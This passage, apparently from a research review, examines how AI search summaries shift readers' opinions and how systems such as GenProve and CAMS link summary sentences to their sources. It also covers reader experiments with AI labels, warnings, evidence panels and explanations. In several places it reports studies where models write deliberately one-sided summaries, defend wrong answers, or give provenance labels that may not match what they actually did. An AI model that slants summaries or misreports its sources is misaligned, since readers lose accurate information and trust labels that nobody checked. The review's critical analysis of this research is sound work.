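There is only indirect evidence that these opinion shifts happen despite disclosure, as people sometimes say. In *Generating the Past*, half of the participants knew whether AI or a person had written their text. If the opinion study reports on the same experiment, its average shift includes that half. But its main text doesn't give their results separately, so the shift could have been larger among people who hadn't been told. Only the knowledge results show directly that the label made little difference.

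Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested how summaries affect opinions using a page more like Google's search results. They showed each of 2,004 US adults a page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had 12 made-up search results, of which four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, at the top of the page or in the middle. The researchers had told GPT-4o to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

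The summaries used only information from the search results, which the control group also saw. People spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one. The experiment therefore mostly isolates the effect of selecting and repeating some of the claims. The table shows how far each summary moved the average answer towards its own position, on six-point scales.

| What people rated | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
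|---|---|---|
| Overall attitude, such as whether drinking raw milk is good or bad | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| How likely they were to do it themselves | 0.15 (could be chance) | 0.35 |
| Related policy, such as restricting sales of raw milk | 0.06 (could be chance) | 0.34 |

Readers of the two summaries differed by nearly 0.8 points in overall attitude, although everyone had the same search results below or around the summary. A summary at the top of the page influenced attitudes somewhat more than one in the middle, but placement had no clear effect on intentions or policy views. The benefit summaries had the most influence on people who knew little about the subject, who probably also have the most reason to search for it.

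In their audit of Google's Overviews, Xu and colleagues write that exposure to AI summaries shifts attitudes and policy support, apparently referring to this experiment. The results don't justify so broad a claim. Only the harm summaries clearly changed views on policy, and the researchers had deliberately made every summary one-sided. An ordinary Overview on raw milk might mention both the supposed benefits and the risk of infection, and its effect could be much smaller.

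The summaries in both experiments could have passed a claim-by-claim check, as could a glowing summary of the tablet review that left out the return. Marking each sentence's source would do little to reveal their slant. To notice the slant, a reader of the raw-milk page would have needed to know that four of the search results described harms and that the summary used none of them.

### From a few minutes to lasting beliefs

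Most of these experiments measured opinions or memories within minutes of reading. In the raw-milk study, half of the participants finished the whole study, including the survey, in less than five minutes. Participants couldn't click the search results, and the web addresses were fictitious, so people who might have looked for a trusted source couldn't. They also hadn't chosen the subject. A parent deciding whether to give a child raw milk might read more carefully, ask a doctor or search again.

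These differences don't all make the experiments exaggerate. Someone who reads one slanted summary may have forgotten it by the weekend, but someone who reads dozens with the same slant could gradually change their mind. Suppose each summary moves a person's opinion by 0.1 points, about as much as GPT-4o's default history did, and a share r of any shift survives until they read the next one. After many summaries, the total shift approaches

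0.1 / (1 − r)

The shift never exceeds 0.1 if nothing survives, approaches 0.2 if half survives, and approaches a full point if 90% survives. None of these opinion experiments measured r, the share that survives. The formula also assumes that every summary is equally persuasive and leans the same way, which is unlikely when people also hear from friends, newspapers and politicians.

*Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), a paper on AI-edited images and video, warns that one false memory can make people more susceptible to further false information. But people also correct one another. A witness who misremembers a road sign may hear about the right one from another witness, and people are likely to contradict a false belief about a well-known event more often than one about an obscure event.

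Even a lasting change in individual readers might not change public opinion much, because summaries with different slants could cancel out. Google's Overviews also change their wording from one search to the next, though a consistent slant could survive the rewording. Agarwal and Sen's two-week experiment with hidden Overviews could have begun to show whether public opinion changes, but its closing survey didn't measure what participants had come to believe.

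## Systems that mark each sentence's relation to its source

Some research systems link each sentence of a summary to the source passage it is based on, and a few also label how the sentence uses that passage. These systems differ mainly in how freely the model can write.

### From quoting to linking afterwards

The strictest systems only quote their source. If asked about the invented drug trial, such a system could copy "Pain fell 18% with the drug and 11% with placebo" from the report, and a program could confirm the quotation by searching the report for it. The system couldn't give the difference of 7 percentage points, because that figure isn't in the report.

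A less strict method selects passages before writing. The system picks out the sentences on enrolment and pain, and the model writes its summary from those alone. The model can now subtract 11 from 18. It could still add from its training that the drug is well tolerated, but a checker has only two source sentences to read.

Other systems give the model all the documents and have it write sentence-level links along with the text. The least strict method lets the model write freely and looks for links afterwards. A program can search for passages that match each sentence, or use signals inside the model, such as attention, which reflects how heavily the model weighted each part of its input. *C²-Cite* (2026) notes that this kind of tracing works on models not trained to cite, but that the second pass requires extra computing. In the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, only 18% of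 the methods that rely on outside documents search for them after writing, while 58% retrieve them before writing.

### What fluent writing costs a checker

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, measured what readers gain and lose as a model moves from quoting to free writing. For each of 480 questions, GPT-4 built an answer mostly from quotations and then rewrote it in three ways. The first rewrite paraphrased everything, the second could shorten the answer and draw conclusions but not add claims, and the third could add claims. The study also tested plain lists of source excerpts and two systems that could attach links after writing, one of them Google's Gemini. Thirty-one people rated the answers and timed themselves checking the links.

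One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer consisted of four quotations about the films and their directors, so the reader had to work out whether the countries matched. The version that could draw conclusions began with "No".

As the model was given more freedom to depart from the quotations, its answers became more fluent and seemed more useful, but a smaller share of their sentences was fully supported. Rewording the quotations was enough to make a sentence take over 40% longer to check, and some of the freest answers took three times as long to check as the quoted ones. The quoted answers had 3 bad citations in a sample of 1,383. In all three, the words were accurate but taken out of context. In one, GPT-4 presented an option from a multiple-choice question about Indian property law as fact.

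Worledge and colleagues report that usefulness rose by more than 200%. A rise that large is impossible on their 1-to-3 scale unless they rescaled the scores, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. The models are also long out of date. The best compromise in the study was the version that could draw conclusions but not add claims. Its answers averaged 33 words, compared with 57 for the quoted answers, and nearly all its citations supported at least part of the sentence they were attached to.

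A later test found that more precise links can make citations worse. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four open models answer questions about long documents and cite either single sentences or larger blocks. They compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. Citation quality was lower with single sentences in every comparison. Blocks of four to eight sentences usually worked best, and the best block size typically improved citation quality by 40% over single sentences, while the answers stayed about equally correct. A sentence that begins "It also reduced swelling" is poor evidence by itself, because the name of the drug is in the sentence before.

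Part of that improvement may come from the scoring. Wang and colleagues count a cited block as relevant if any of it supports the statement. If only one of four sentences is relevant, citing them separately scores 25% for precision, while citing them as one block scores 100%. The researchers score recall, their other measure, on all the cited text together, which avoids this problem. Readers also have to search a larger block for the part they need.

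### A label on every link

*TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) is a test in which models trace finished sentences to their sources and label each relation as quotation, compression, inference or "others". Wei and colleagues took the first three labels and trained a model, GenProve, to write them along with its answer.

Each link in GenProve is a triple of document, source sentence and relation. If the trial report's three sentences have the numbers 1 to 3, the first sentence of the invented summary needs two triples:

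| Summary sentence | Triples |
|---|---|
| In a trial of 120 adults, the drug beat placebo by 7 percentage points. | (report, 1, compression) and (report, 2, inference) |
| It is well tolerated. | None fits |

To train the model, Wei and colleagues built a dataset called ReFInE from an existing collection of questions, source documents and long answers. GPT-4o proposed triples for each answer sentence, and three annotators removed or corrected badly formed examples. Three experts then checked whether the cited sentences fully supported the answer and whether each relation was right, and corrected or discarded whatever failed. The dataset has 12,540 "instances" for the first stage of training, 5,256 for the second and 4,838 for testing. These are probably triples rather than whole answers, because the paper's averages imply only about 2,900 answers in total.

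In the first stage, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 learned to imitate the labelled answers. In the second, the model wrote several answers to each question, and a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score included one part for similarity to the reference answer and another for the triples.

The triples score compares each reference sentence with the most similar sentence in the model's answer. Precision is the share of the model's triples that are in the reference, recall is the share of the reference triples that the model produced, and F1 combines the two as it does for citations.

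Suppose the reference has the two triples in the table, and the model finds both source sentences but labels both relations as compression. One of its two triples matches, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. If the model had left out the second link, precision would be 1, recall 0.5 and F1 about 0.67. The model therefore scores better for omitting a link than for giving the right source sentence with the wrong relation, even though a reader would usually prefer to have the link.

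### How GenProve compared with 14 other models

The table compares GenProve with four of the 14 models in the test. The F1 scores are out of 100, and the last three columns give human ratings, from 0 to 5, of how well each model handled each relation.

| Model | F1 for triples | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 51.2 | 4.16 | 2.57 | 1.94 |
| GLM-4.5 | 44.6 | 3.59 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
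| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9 | 3.95 | 1.28 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 32.5 | 3.36 | 0.82 | 1.26 |
| GPT-5 | 17.9 | 3.22 | 2.33 | 0.63 |

GenProve came first, but it had trained on examples from the same dataset, while the others had only a prompt with one worked example. Some of its lead must come from learning how the dataset's annotators chose and labelled evidence. GPT-5's F1 was among the lowest, yet human raters gave its links 3.17 out of 5 overall, the third-highest score, so it may often have chosen good evidence that differed from the annotators' reference.

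Nearly all of the gain in F1 came from the first stage, imitation, which raised Qwen3-8B from 32.5 to 50.5. The second stage, reinforcement learning, added less than a point. It did more for an AI judge's combined rating of the answers and links, which rose from 2.62 to 3.14 out of 5. When Wei and colleagues rewarded only the triples, F1 reached 60.3, but the answers became much less like the reference answers.

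Every model in the table scored lowest on inference except Qwen3-8B, which scored lowest on compression. A model can find a quotation by matching its words to the source, but an inference may share hardly any words with the source and may require facts from two documents plus a step of reasoning that neither contains. Quotations also dominate ReFInE, so GenProve had fewer inferences to learn from.

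The boundary between the labels is also unclear. "The drug beat placebo by 7 percentage points" could pass for a compression of the report's second sentence, since it restates two numbers as one. In *TROVE*, GPT-4o labelled 311 of 672 inferences as compression and only 299 correctly, even after a search program had narrowed down the source sentences. The human annotators also agreed less on the relation (0.49 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on the source (0.60 to 0.74).

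The scoring rules probably make the task look harder than it is. A model got zero for inference if the reference contained an inference and the model never used an inference label in its answer, even if it had linked to the right evidence and labeled the relation compression. The low scores therefore combine failures to find the evidence with failures to name the relation.

### No label for an addition

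GenProve has no label for "It is well tolerated", the claim in the invented summary that most needs a mark, because all three of its relations assume that a source sentence supports the claim. The model can leave the claim out, write it without a triple, or attach a false triple such as (report, 2, inference).

A missing triple doesn't reliably show that the model invented a sentence. The test's instructions tell models not to tag sentences without factual content, such as "To summarize", so leaving out the triple can be correct. Wei and colleagues also found that models sometimes fail to tag sentences that do have support.

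The "others" label in *TROVE* wouldn't solve this, because it covers relations such as contradiction and negation, which still require a source sentence. GPT-4o recognised only 7 of 28 examples, and Wei and colleagues dropped the label as too rare and too vague to train on.

The datasets contain no added claims labeled as additions, so a model can't learn from them to mark its own. Zhu and colleagues used existing texts without hallucinations and name this as a limitation. In ReFInE, the experts removed answers that went beyond their sources, which is sensible for teaching a model to stay with its documents.

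The training score doesn't reliably separate source claims from model additions either. Suppose the reference answer is only the first sentence of the invented summary, and the model reproduces it perfectly, then adds that the drug is well tolerated. The triples score stays at 100%, because it averages over the reference sentences and leaves out the extra one. The similarity score probably falls by half, because it averages over the model's sentences and the addition resembles nothing in the reference. But adding "A larger trial is needed" would probably lower the similarity score just as much, even though that sentence comes from the report.

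An addition can also appear in the same sentence as a supported claim. If the summary had read "the drug beat placebo by 7 percentage points and was well tolerated", the sentence could carry the same two correct triples, and only a reader who opened the report would notice that the triples cover just the first half of the sentence. Labeling each claim separately would fix this.

The triples can also help readers find omissions in summaries of short sources. None of them points to the report's third sentence, which calls for a larger trial, so a display of unused source sentences would show readers that the summary left it out. For a 40-page report, that list would be too long to help.

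### Links that always lead somewhere

A model that writes its own links to the source can get the locations wrong. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes CAMS, a system that prevents this when summarising several news stories about the same event. Claude Opus 4.8 first splits each story into atomic claims and copies out the words supporting each one. An ordinary program then searches the story for those words and records their position. If it can't find a close enough match, it discards the claim.

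CAMS then groups equivalent claims from different stories and gives each group a number. It selects the important groups, and the model writes the summary from them, ending every sentence with the numbers of the groups it used. The program looks up each number in its stored table and deletes any sentence whose numbers it can't read. No model writes the final address, so every link leads to a real passage even if the model performs badly.

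The passage may still not support the sentence. In the drug example, the model could extract the claim "The drug is well tolerated" and copy "Pain fell 18% with the drug" as its evidence. The program would find those words in the report and record a valid link.

Guan lists five ways in which support can fail and estimates how often each occurs:

| Error | Example | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| The claim misreads its quotation | A fall in pain becomes good tolerability | 10% of claims, or 6% after filtering |
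| The model fills in the wrong context | "The drug" becomes the name of another drug | 12% |
| The program finds the wrong occurrence of the words | The same phrase appears under two trials | 4% |
| CAMS groups claims that differ | "18%" and "about a fifth" go together | 3% |
| The automatic check is wrong | A model accepts an unsupported claim | Measured only for conflicts between sources: 19% of reported conflicts were false, and it missed 35% of real ones |

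These rates shouldn't be added together, because one claim can have several errors and later steps catch some of them. The last row is only indirect evidence, since the model that looks for conflicts isn't the one that checks support. The grouping error looks larger by another measure, with one in ten pairs of grouped claims failing to match.

The 12% for wrong context results from making each claim understandable by itself. That step addresses the problem Wang and colleagues found with single sentences by replacing "it" with the drug's name, but the model sometimes supplies the wrong name.

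Three graduate students judged 89% of CAMS's claims fully supported and took an average of 9 seconds to check each claim. The figures were 82% and 14 seconds for an earlier system that also selects passages before writing, and 68% and 31 seconds for a model that cited whole passages. The students saw the cited text directly below each claim and couldn't open the rest of the story, so checking a real web page would probably take longer. CAMS costs about eight times as much to run as the simplest system and takes 65 seconds longer per summary, but a reader makes up that time after checking three claims.

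CAMS can also show disagreements like the one over the release year of *Good Grief*. In one set of stories about a drug recall, a company blamed a supplier's solvent, while investigators traced the contamination to the company's own plant. An ordinary AI summary gave only the company's version. In a separate test on stories with known conflicts, CAMS presented both sides in 61% of cases and the ordinary model did so in 18%.

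### Before or after writing

For high-stakes uses, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, recommend adding source links after the text is written. Human raters found the claims properly supported in 78% of answers produced this way, compared with 69% when the model wrote the links along with the text. However, the methods differed in more than timing, and some of the automatic scores are hard to reconcile. On one dataset, the paper reports 94% correctness for links written with the text. By the paper's definition, that score requires finding at least 89% of the reference citations, but the paper reports coverage of those citations as 27%.

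Guan compared two versions of CAMS that differed only in when links were assigned. Precision was 84% with links assigned before writing and 79% with links added afterwards. Guan concludes that the main benefit of linking first is the guarantee that every sentence has a link.

That guarantee isn't always an advantage. When CAMS added links afterwards, 11% of sentences got none because no passage matched well enough. A missing link is closer to a "no source found" label than anything in GenProve, though some of those sentences presumably had support that the search missed.

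When citations are added probably matters less than whether the model has access to the sources while it writes. Worledge and colleagues found full support for only 43% of sentences when GPT-4 answered from memory and a program added links later. In CAMS, where the model wrote from extracted claims in both cases, the timing made little difference. Saxena and colleagues also found that retrieving documents improved citations more than any other change.

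### When a model labels its own text

When a model labels the provenance of a sentence it wrote, the label is also a claim and can be wrong in the same ways. If GenProve attached (report, 2, inference) to "It is well tolerated", that label would look the same as the correct label on the 7 percentage points. A wrong label could do more harm than a missing one if readers assumed that someone had checked it. Wei and colleagues list such over-reliance among the risks of their system.

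Models don't always follow their own stated judgments when they write. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave twelve models suggested answers from outside sources and separately asked whether those answers were valid. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected an answer still used it 93% to 100% of the time when it was suggested. When the researchers changed a model's answer by intervening on its internals, its stated judgment could change to match. The study didn't test provenance labels, but a model could presumably make the same kind of mistake with them by writing a claim first and then choosing a label to fit it.

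Labels that a model writes for its own sentences can still be informative. In Jiao and colleagues' test with weak web sources, GPT-4o's labels included doubts that were missing from its prose. Knowing when to believe the labels requires evidence from outside the model.

In *Thinking Through Signs*, De Souza, Barbosa and colleagues (2026) asked three AI systems to condense three philosophy papers to a quarter of their length. They also gave one system, Claude, detailed instructions to label its own text, for example as reformulation or compression. They then measured the results with Voyant, a text-analysis program that doesn't use a language model.

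Voyant showed that the two systems without these instructions had cut the papers to about 12% of their length and did not disclose this. It also showed that they had changed the emphasis of one paper. Words related to responsibility were 17% as common as words related to trust in the original, 16% as common in Claude's version, and 60% and 31% as common in the other two. Claude had an advantage because its instructions drew on Voyant's word statistics. Word counts can expose a change of emphasis that sentence-by-sentence labels would miss, but they can't establish whether a sentence is true to its source.

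Claude's labels, like GenProve's, did not include one for additions. The closest was "framing injection", which the instructions reserved for text that contributes no new content. When asked to compare the three versions, Claude warned that an appearance of rigour could make readers overconfident.

For summaries with triples, an outside checker could verify some labels with almost no risk of error. A program can search for a quotation, confirm that a cited sentence exists and redo the subtraction behind the 7 percentage points. For compression and most other inferences, a person or a second model has to judge the meaning. Such a checker can also find that nothing in the sources supports the sentence, a result for which GenProve has no label.

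Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences, 100 of them additions, and labels every one as supported. An outside checker catches 80 of the additions and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900 sentences. Then 64% of its flags are correct, and only 2.3% of the unflagged sentences are additions, down from 10% before the check. If the checker makes the same kinds of mistakes as the model and catches only 30 additions, 7.6% of the unflagged sentences are additions.

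Guan scored CAMS's links with two automatic judges. One was similar to the judge CAMS uses to repair its own sentences, and it gave the links a precision of 88%, while a separate judge gave 84%. The earlier system that selects passages first scored only 2 points lower with the separate judge, so the related judge seems to have raised CAMS's score slightly. Even the separate judge had learned from some of the same data, so the only fully independent check was by the three graduate students, who read 255 claims from each system.

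## Reader experiments with AI labels and source displays

An accurate provenance label is useful only if readers notice it and act on it. Researchers have tested several designs on readers, most simpler than the sentence-level links of GenProve or CAMS. The table shows how each design might appear beside the invented summary of the drug trial: "In a trial of 120 adults, the drug beat placebo by 7 percentage points. It is well tolerated."

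| Design | What a reader might see | What the reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | "Made with AI" | Whether any of the claims has support |
| General warning | "AI can make mistakes" | Which claim is the mistake |
| Confidence indicator | "85% confident" | What the 85% refers to |
| Source link | The title of the trial report | What the report contains |
| Retrieved passage | "Pain fell 18% with the drug and 11% with placebo" | Whether the rest of the report mentions side effects |
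| Model explanation | "The report supports this because…" | Whether the explanation is right |

A design can change how much people trust a text without helping them find its errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier studies by whether they measured scepticism (roughly, doubting an answer), verification (checking it) or reliance (acting on it). Many experiments measure only one of these.

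### Doubting true and false headlines alike

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines styled as Facebook posts to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Half of the headlines were true. ChatGPT wrote some and people wrote the rest.

In the first of two studies, an AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.21 points on a six-point scale. The label lowered ratings about as much when the researchers deliberately put it on headlines written by people, and it affected true and false headlines about equally.

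Without labels, people rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones. An AI label that lowers both ratings by the same amount leaves that gap unchanged, so readers become more doubtful but no better at telling true from false. A "False" label on the false headlines lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.58 points and had no clear effect on the true ones, which would widen the gap to about 1.9 points.

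The second study tested what people thought the AI label meant. The label had no clear effect on people who had read that AI only polished a journalist's article, or only wrote a first draft from a journalist's sources. It lowered ratings among people who had read that AI chose the topic and wrote everything, and lowered them about as much among people who were given no definition. People who see "AI-generated" without an explanation therefore seem to assume that no journalist was involved.

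Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested an AI label on a whole article with 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. The participants came from a panel that recruits people at random from postal addresses, which gives a better sample than the volunteers in most such studies. Everyone read an article about universal basic income on a page that looked like BBC News. For half of them, it ended with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence."

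The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also reduced people's interest in the policy but not their support for it. The drop in perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. More than half of the people asked had heard little or nothing about the technology, or weren't sure whether they had, so the label might have less effect now.

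Labels don't seem to make a text less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about public policies moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between an AI label, a human label and no label. This was true even though 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it. In the accident-video experiment, people made about as many errors whether they thought AI or a person had written the summary.

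*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Writers who disclose their AI use may therefore be trusted less than writers who hide it.

A detailed AI disclosure can lower trust more than a brief one. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), 40 people read news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. The articles came with no disclosure, one line about AI, or a paragraph that also covered human review and how to report errors. The paragraph lowered trust and made people less willing to subscribe, but the single line didn't. Yet about two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed version.

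Both disclosures made people check sources more often, especially the detailed one. This is rare evidence that an AI label can lead to checking, but it is weak. Everyone read articles without disclosures in the first session, so part of the increase could be due to practice. To check a source, participants used a token from a supply they believed was limited. They saw only the news organisation's logo and the original headline, so they could hardly have found an error in the article that way. In interviews, they mostly said they had checked because the topic interested them.

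### Warnings and corrections

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested whether a warning that gives readers a reason to doubt AI in general protects them from a particular misleading text. Their two experiments had 1,223 participants, most of whom read a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. The researchers made the article by editing text from ChatGPT. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in AI-generated information and their agreement with statements about the theory, which measured how far they relied on the article.

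In the first experiment, some people first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI can repeat human biases and produce false claims. They trusted AI less than people who hadn't read it, but relied on the article about as much. ChatGPT's disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", affected neither trust nor reliance.

The second experiment added a 77-word correction after the article. According to the correction, fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and critics argued that trickle-down policies mostly help the wealthy. People who read the correction relied less on the article. A longer version of the advance warning again had no statistically clear effect. The answers of people who read both the warning and the correction didn't differ detectably from those of people who had never seen the misleading article.

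The warning reduced reliance by 0.25 standard deviations and the correction by 0.36, but the difference between the two wasn't statistically significant. With about 100 people per group, an experiment would miss a true effect of 0.25 more often than it would detect it, so these results don't establish that corrections work and warnings don't.

Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* reports that, in the studies it reviewed, explanations given in advance made misinformation 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations less credible. The 0.25 figure is within that range, but the data from Spearing and colleagues' first experiment favoured no effect, so advance warnings probably help a little at most.

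Like the "False" labels on headlines, the correction also depended on somebody knowing that the article was misleading and why. A general warning is much easier to provide because it can appear under every answer, true or false. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the possibility that people stop noticing standard disclaimers after seeing them repeatedly. An experiment that shows each person one warning can't test that, so warnings may work less well in daily use than in these studies.

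### An evidence display that was always right

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, tested an evidence display they call provenance density. A panel beside the text shows the number of verified claims, such as "5/5", and lists some of the sources.

The 81 participants each read three short academic summaries, on the history of silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. Some summaries were accurate, and others contained invented details such as a "Hua Dynasty". Each person saw one summary with no signal, one with an AI label and one with the evidence panel, and rated how factual each was from 0 to 10.

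| Display | Fabricated summaries | True summaries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| AI label | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
| Evidence panel | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

Without a signal, people showed no sign of being able to tell the true summaries from the fabricated ones. The fabricated summaries scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be chance. With the evidence panel, the true summaries scored 4.15 points higher than the fabricated ones.

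However, the researchers set the panel to show strong evidence for every true summary and no evidence for any fabricated one, because they wanted to know whether people would use a correct signal. The 4.15 points measure how closely readers follow such a panel when they cannot know it is always right.

Zhang and colleagues tested the real scoring method separately, on 200 answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to factual questions. The method splits an answer into claims and searches the web for each one. A search result s then gives a claim c this much support:

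w(s, c) = reputation of the site × (share of the claim's keywords found in the result)³

Reputation is 1 for sites such as Wikipedia and Reuters, 0.1 for sites such as Reddit, and 0.5 for most others. A Wikipedia result containing three of a claim's four keywords would therefore add 0.75³, or about 0.42. The score for the whole answer is

D = (1 − P) × tanh( (1/5) × Σ (Σ w(s, c))^1.2 )

The inner sum runs over the search results for a claim, and the outer sum runs over the claims. The tanh function keeps the result below 1. To find P, the system asks the model the same question five times and calculates the share of answer pairs that contradict each other.

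The formula counts matching keywords without checking whether the page agrees with the claim. It also adds up the support without dividing by the number of claims, so an unsupported claim doesn't lower the score. For example, adding "It is well tolerated" to a well-supported summary would leave D unchanged, unless the addition made the model's repeated answers contradict each other.

For the same reason, a longer answer can score higher than a shorter one with equally good evidence. Answers about long-established facts averaged 0.79, compared with 0.64 for answers about recent events. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the score reflects how settled the knowledge is. The answers about established facts were also nearly twice as long, which could explain part of the difference.

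The researchers used AUC to measure how well D separated accurate answers from hallucinated ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen accurate answer scores higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. D's AUC was 0.535, compared with 0.470 for the web evidence alone and 0.601 for the contradiction check alone. The contradiction check scored 0.918 on recent events, but GPT-4o, working without reference answers, judged only three of the 50 answers there to be hallucinated.

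The 4.15 shows that readers will follow a clear signal, and the 0.535 shows that this method can't yet provide a reliable one. A rough calculation combines the two. Suppose readers respond only to the panel, giving a text 8.08 when the panel shows strong evidence and 3.93 when it shows none. Suppose also that the panel is right with probability a, for true and fabricated texts alike. The average gap between their ratings is then

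4.15 × (2a − 1)

Under these assumptions, a panel with an AUC of 0.535 is right 53.5% of the time, so the gap shrinks to 0.29 points. Some readers would be worse off than with no panel, because a fabricated text would score about 8 instead of 6.28 if the panel wrongly endorsed it.

The experiment's design also makes the ratings uncertain. Without a signal, the true summary was always about quantum computing, while the fabricated ones were about silk or matcha. If people found quantum computing harder to believe, that alone would make them look worse at spotting fabrications when there was no signal. It could also explain why the AI label seemed to help, because the only fabricated summary with that label was about quantum computing. The label didn't indicate which summaries were true, since it appeared on both true and fabricated ones.

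Only about 27 people saw the panel beside a fabricated summary, and the topic was always matcha. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend repeating the experiment with every combination. The panel's effect is so large that a repeat would probably still find some of it.

Even a perfect version of the panel wouldn't measure faithfulness, because it searches the web at large and not just the sources a summary cites.

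### Where to put the sources

Other designs leave the judgment to readers and make the sources easier to use. Showing sources can affect trust even if nobody reads them. Altay and Gilardi cite an earlier American study by Toff and Simon, in which an AI label on a news article reduced trust much less when the page also listed the sources the AI had used.

People may not use available sources to correct a wrong answer. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), people answering health questions got fewer right when an AI Overview gave the wrong answer, and they visited few pages.

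He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, tested whether the layout of citations makes a difference. They asked 372 people to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, with help from a chatbot that searched the web. The participants had to send at least four messages and cite at least four sources. The chatbot showed its sources in one of four ways:

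- in a list hidden behind a button
- on a card that appeared when the mouse moved over a citation
- in a list at the end of each answer
- in a sidebar, with each source next to the sentence that cited it

The layout had no significant effect on how much people trusted the chatbot or how transparent they found it, but people with the hidden list spent an average of 69 seconds reading sources they had opened, compared with 23 seconds for people with the pop-up cards. Each card includes a short extract, which people may have found sufficient. With every layout, people opened fewer than one full source per message on average.

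A language model then scored the essays for critical thinking. Essays by people with the sidebar tended to score higher when the chatbot had given more citations, while scores with the other layouts mostly stayed level or fell. For combining several sources, the published coefficients imply that essays written with the sidebar scored higher than those written with the hidden list above about 22 citations per conversation. The average conversation had about 26, so the typical benefit was small. With few citations, the sidebar seemed to lower scores.

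He and Liu didn't control the number of citations, which depended on what people asked and how long they continued. People who received many citations may have been more interested or more thorough to begin with. The researchers also planted no errors in the chatbot's answers, so the study can't show whether any layout helps people find errors.

### Full article, passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) did include errors, and they asked 162 participants to judge AI answers against a source. The participants worked with three articles about the conservation of threatened animals. For each article, they marked five short AI answers as correct or incorrect. The answers covered points such as where the study took place and what it found.

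About 30% of the answers were wrong. The main finding of one article was that feeding predators cut attacks on the nests of capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%. The wrong version replaced this with a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

One group checked the answers against the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked most relevant to each answer, and the third saw an AI explanation of the answer.

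| Support | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Judgments that were right | Errors caught (estimate) | Correct answers accepted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% | 74% | 91% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% | 81% | 84% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% | 40% | 98% |

The two estimated columns assume that exactly 30% of answers were wrong in every group. If c is the share of errors caught, then

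share accepted − share judged correctly = 0.3 × (1 − 2c)

People with AI explanations therefore missed about 60% of the errors. The study found that they were significantly worse at catching errors than either of the other groups. But overall accuracy didn't differ significantly among the three groups, because people with explanations made up for the errors they missed by accepting nearly all the correct answers.

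Overall accuracy would be even more misleading in ordinary use, where errors are rarer. If 11% of answers were wrong and people behaved as they did in the experiment, those given explanations would judge 92% of answers correctly and those given passages 84%, even though the passage group would catch twice as many errors. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would score 89%.

This experiment tested an unusually bad kind of explanation. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", and it only sometimes objected to a wrong one. The result is good evidence against showing readers an explanation written to defend an answer. A model asked to look for errors might be far more useful.

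People considered the explanations no more trustworthy than the passages or the full article. But they trusted the AI that wrote the answers more when they saw explanations, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 with passages and 4.1 with the full article. An explanation can therefore make people trust an answer more even if they don't find the explanation especially convincing.

The passages saved time without reducing the number of errors people caught, but they made people reject more correct answers. They also seemed to work less well for lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article. For those answers, people with the full article were clearly more accurate than people with explanations, but the difference between the full article and passages could have been due to chance. A passage also can't show that something is missing from the source. To confirm that the trial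 report never mentions side effects, a reader would need the whole report or a reliable search of it.

All the participants knew their task was to find errors, and the researchers excluded work by people who hadn't opened the supporting material. Most readers of AI summaries never open a source, so showing passages on the same screen might help them more than this comparison suggests.

### Unfolding a sentence into its evidence

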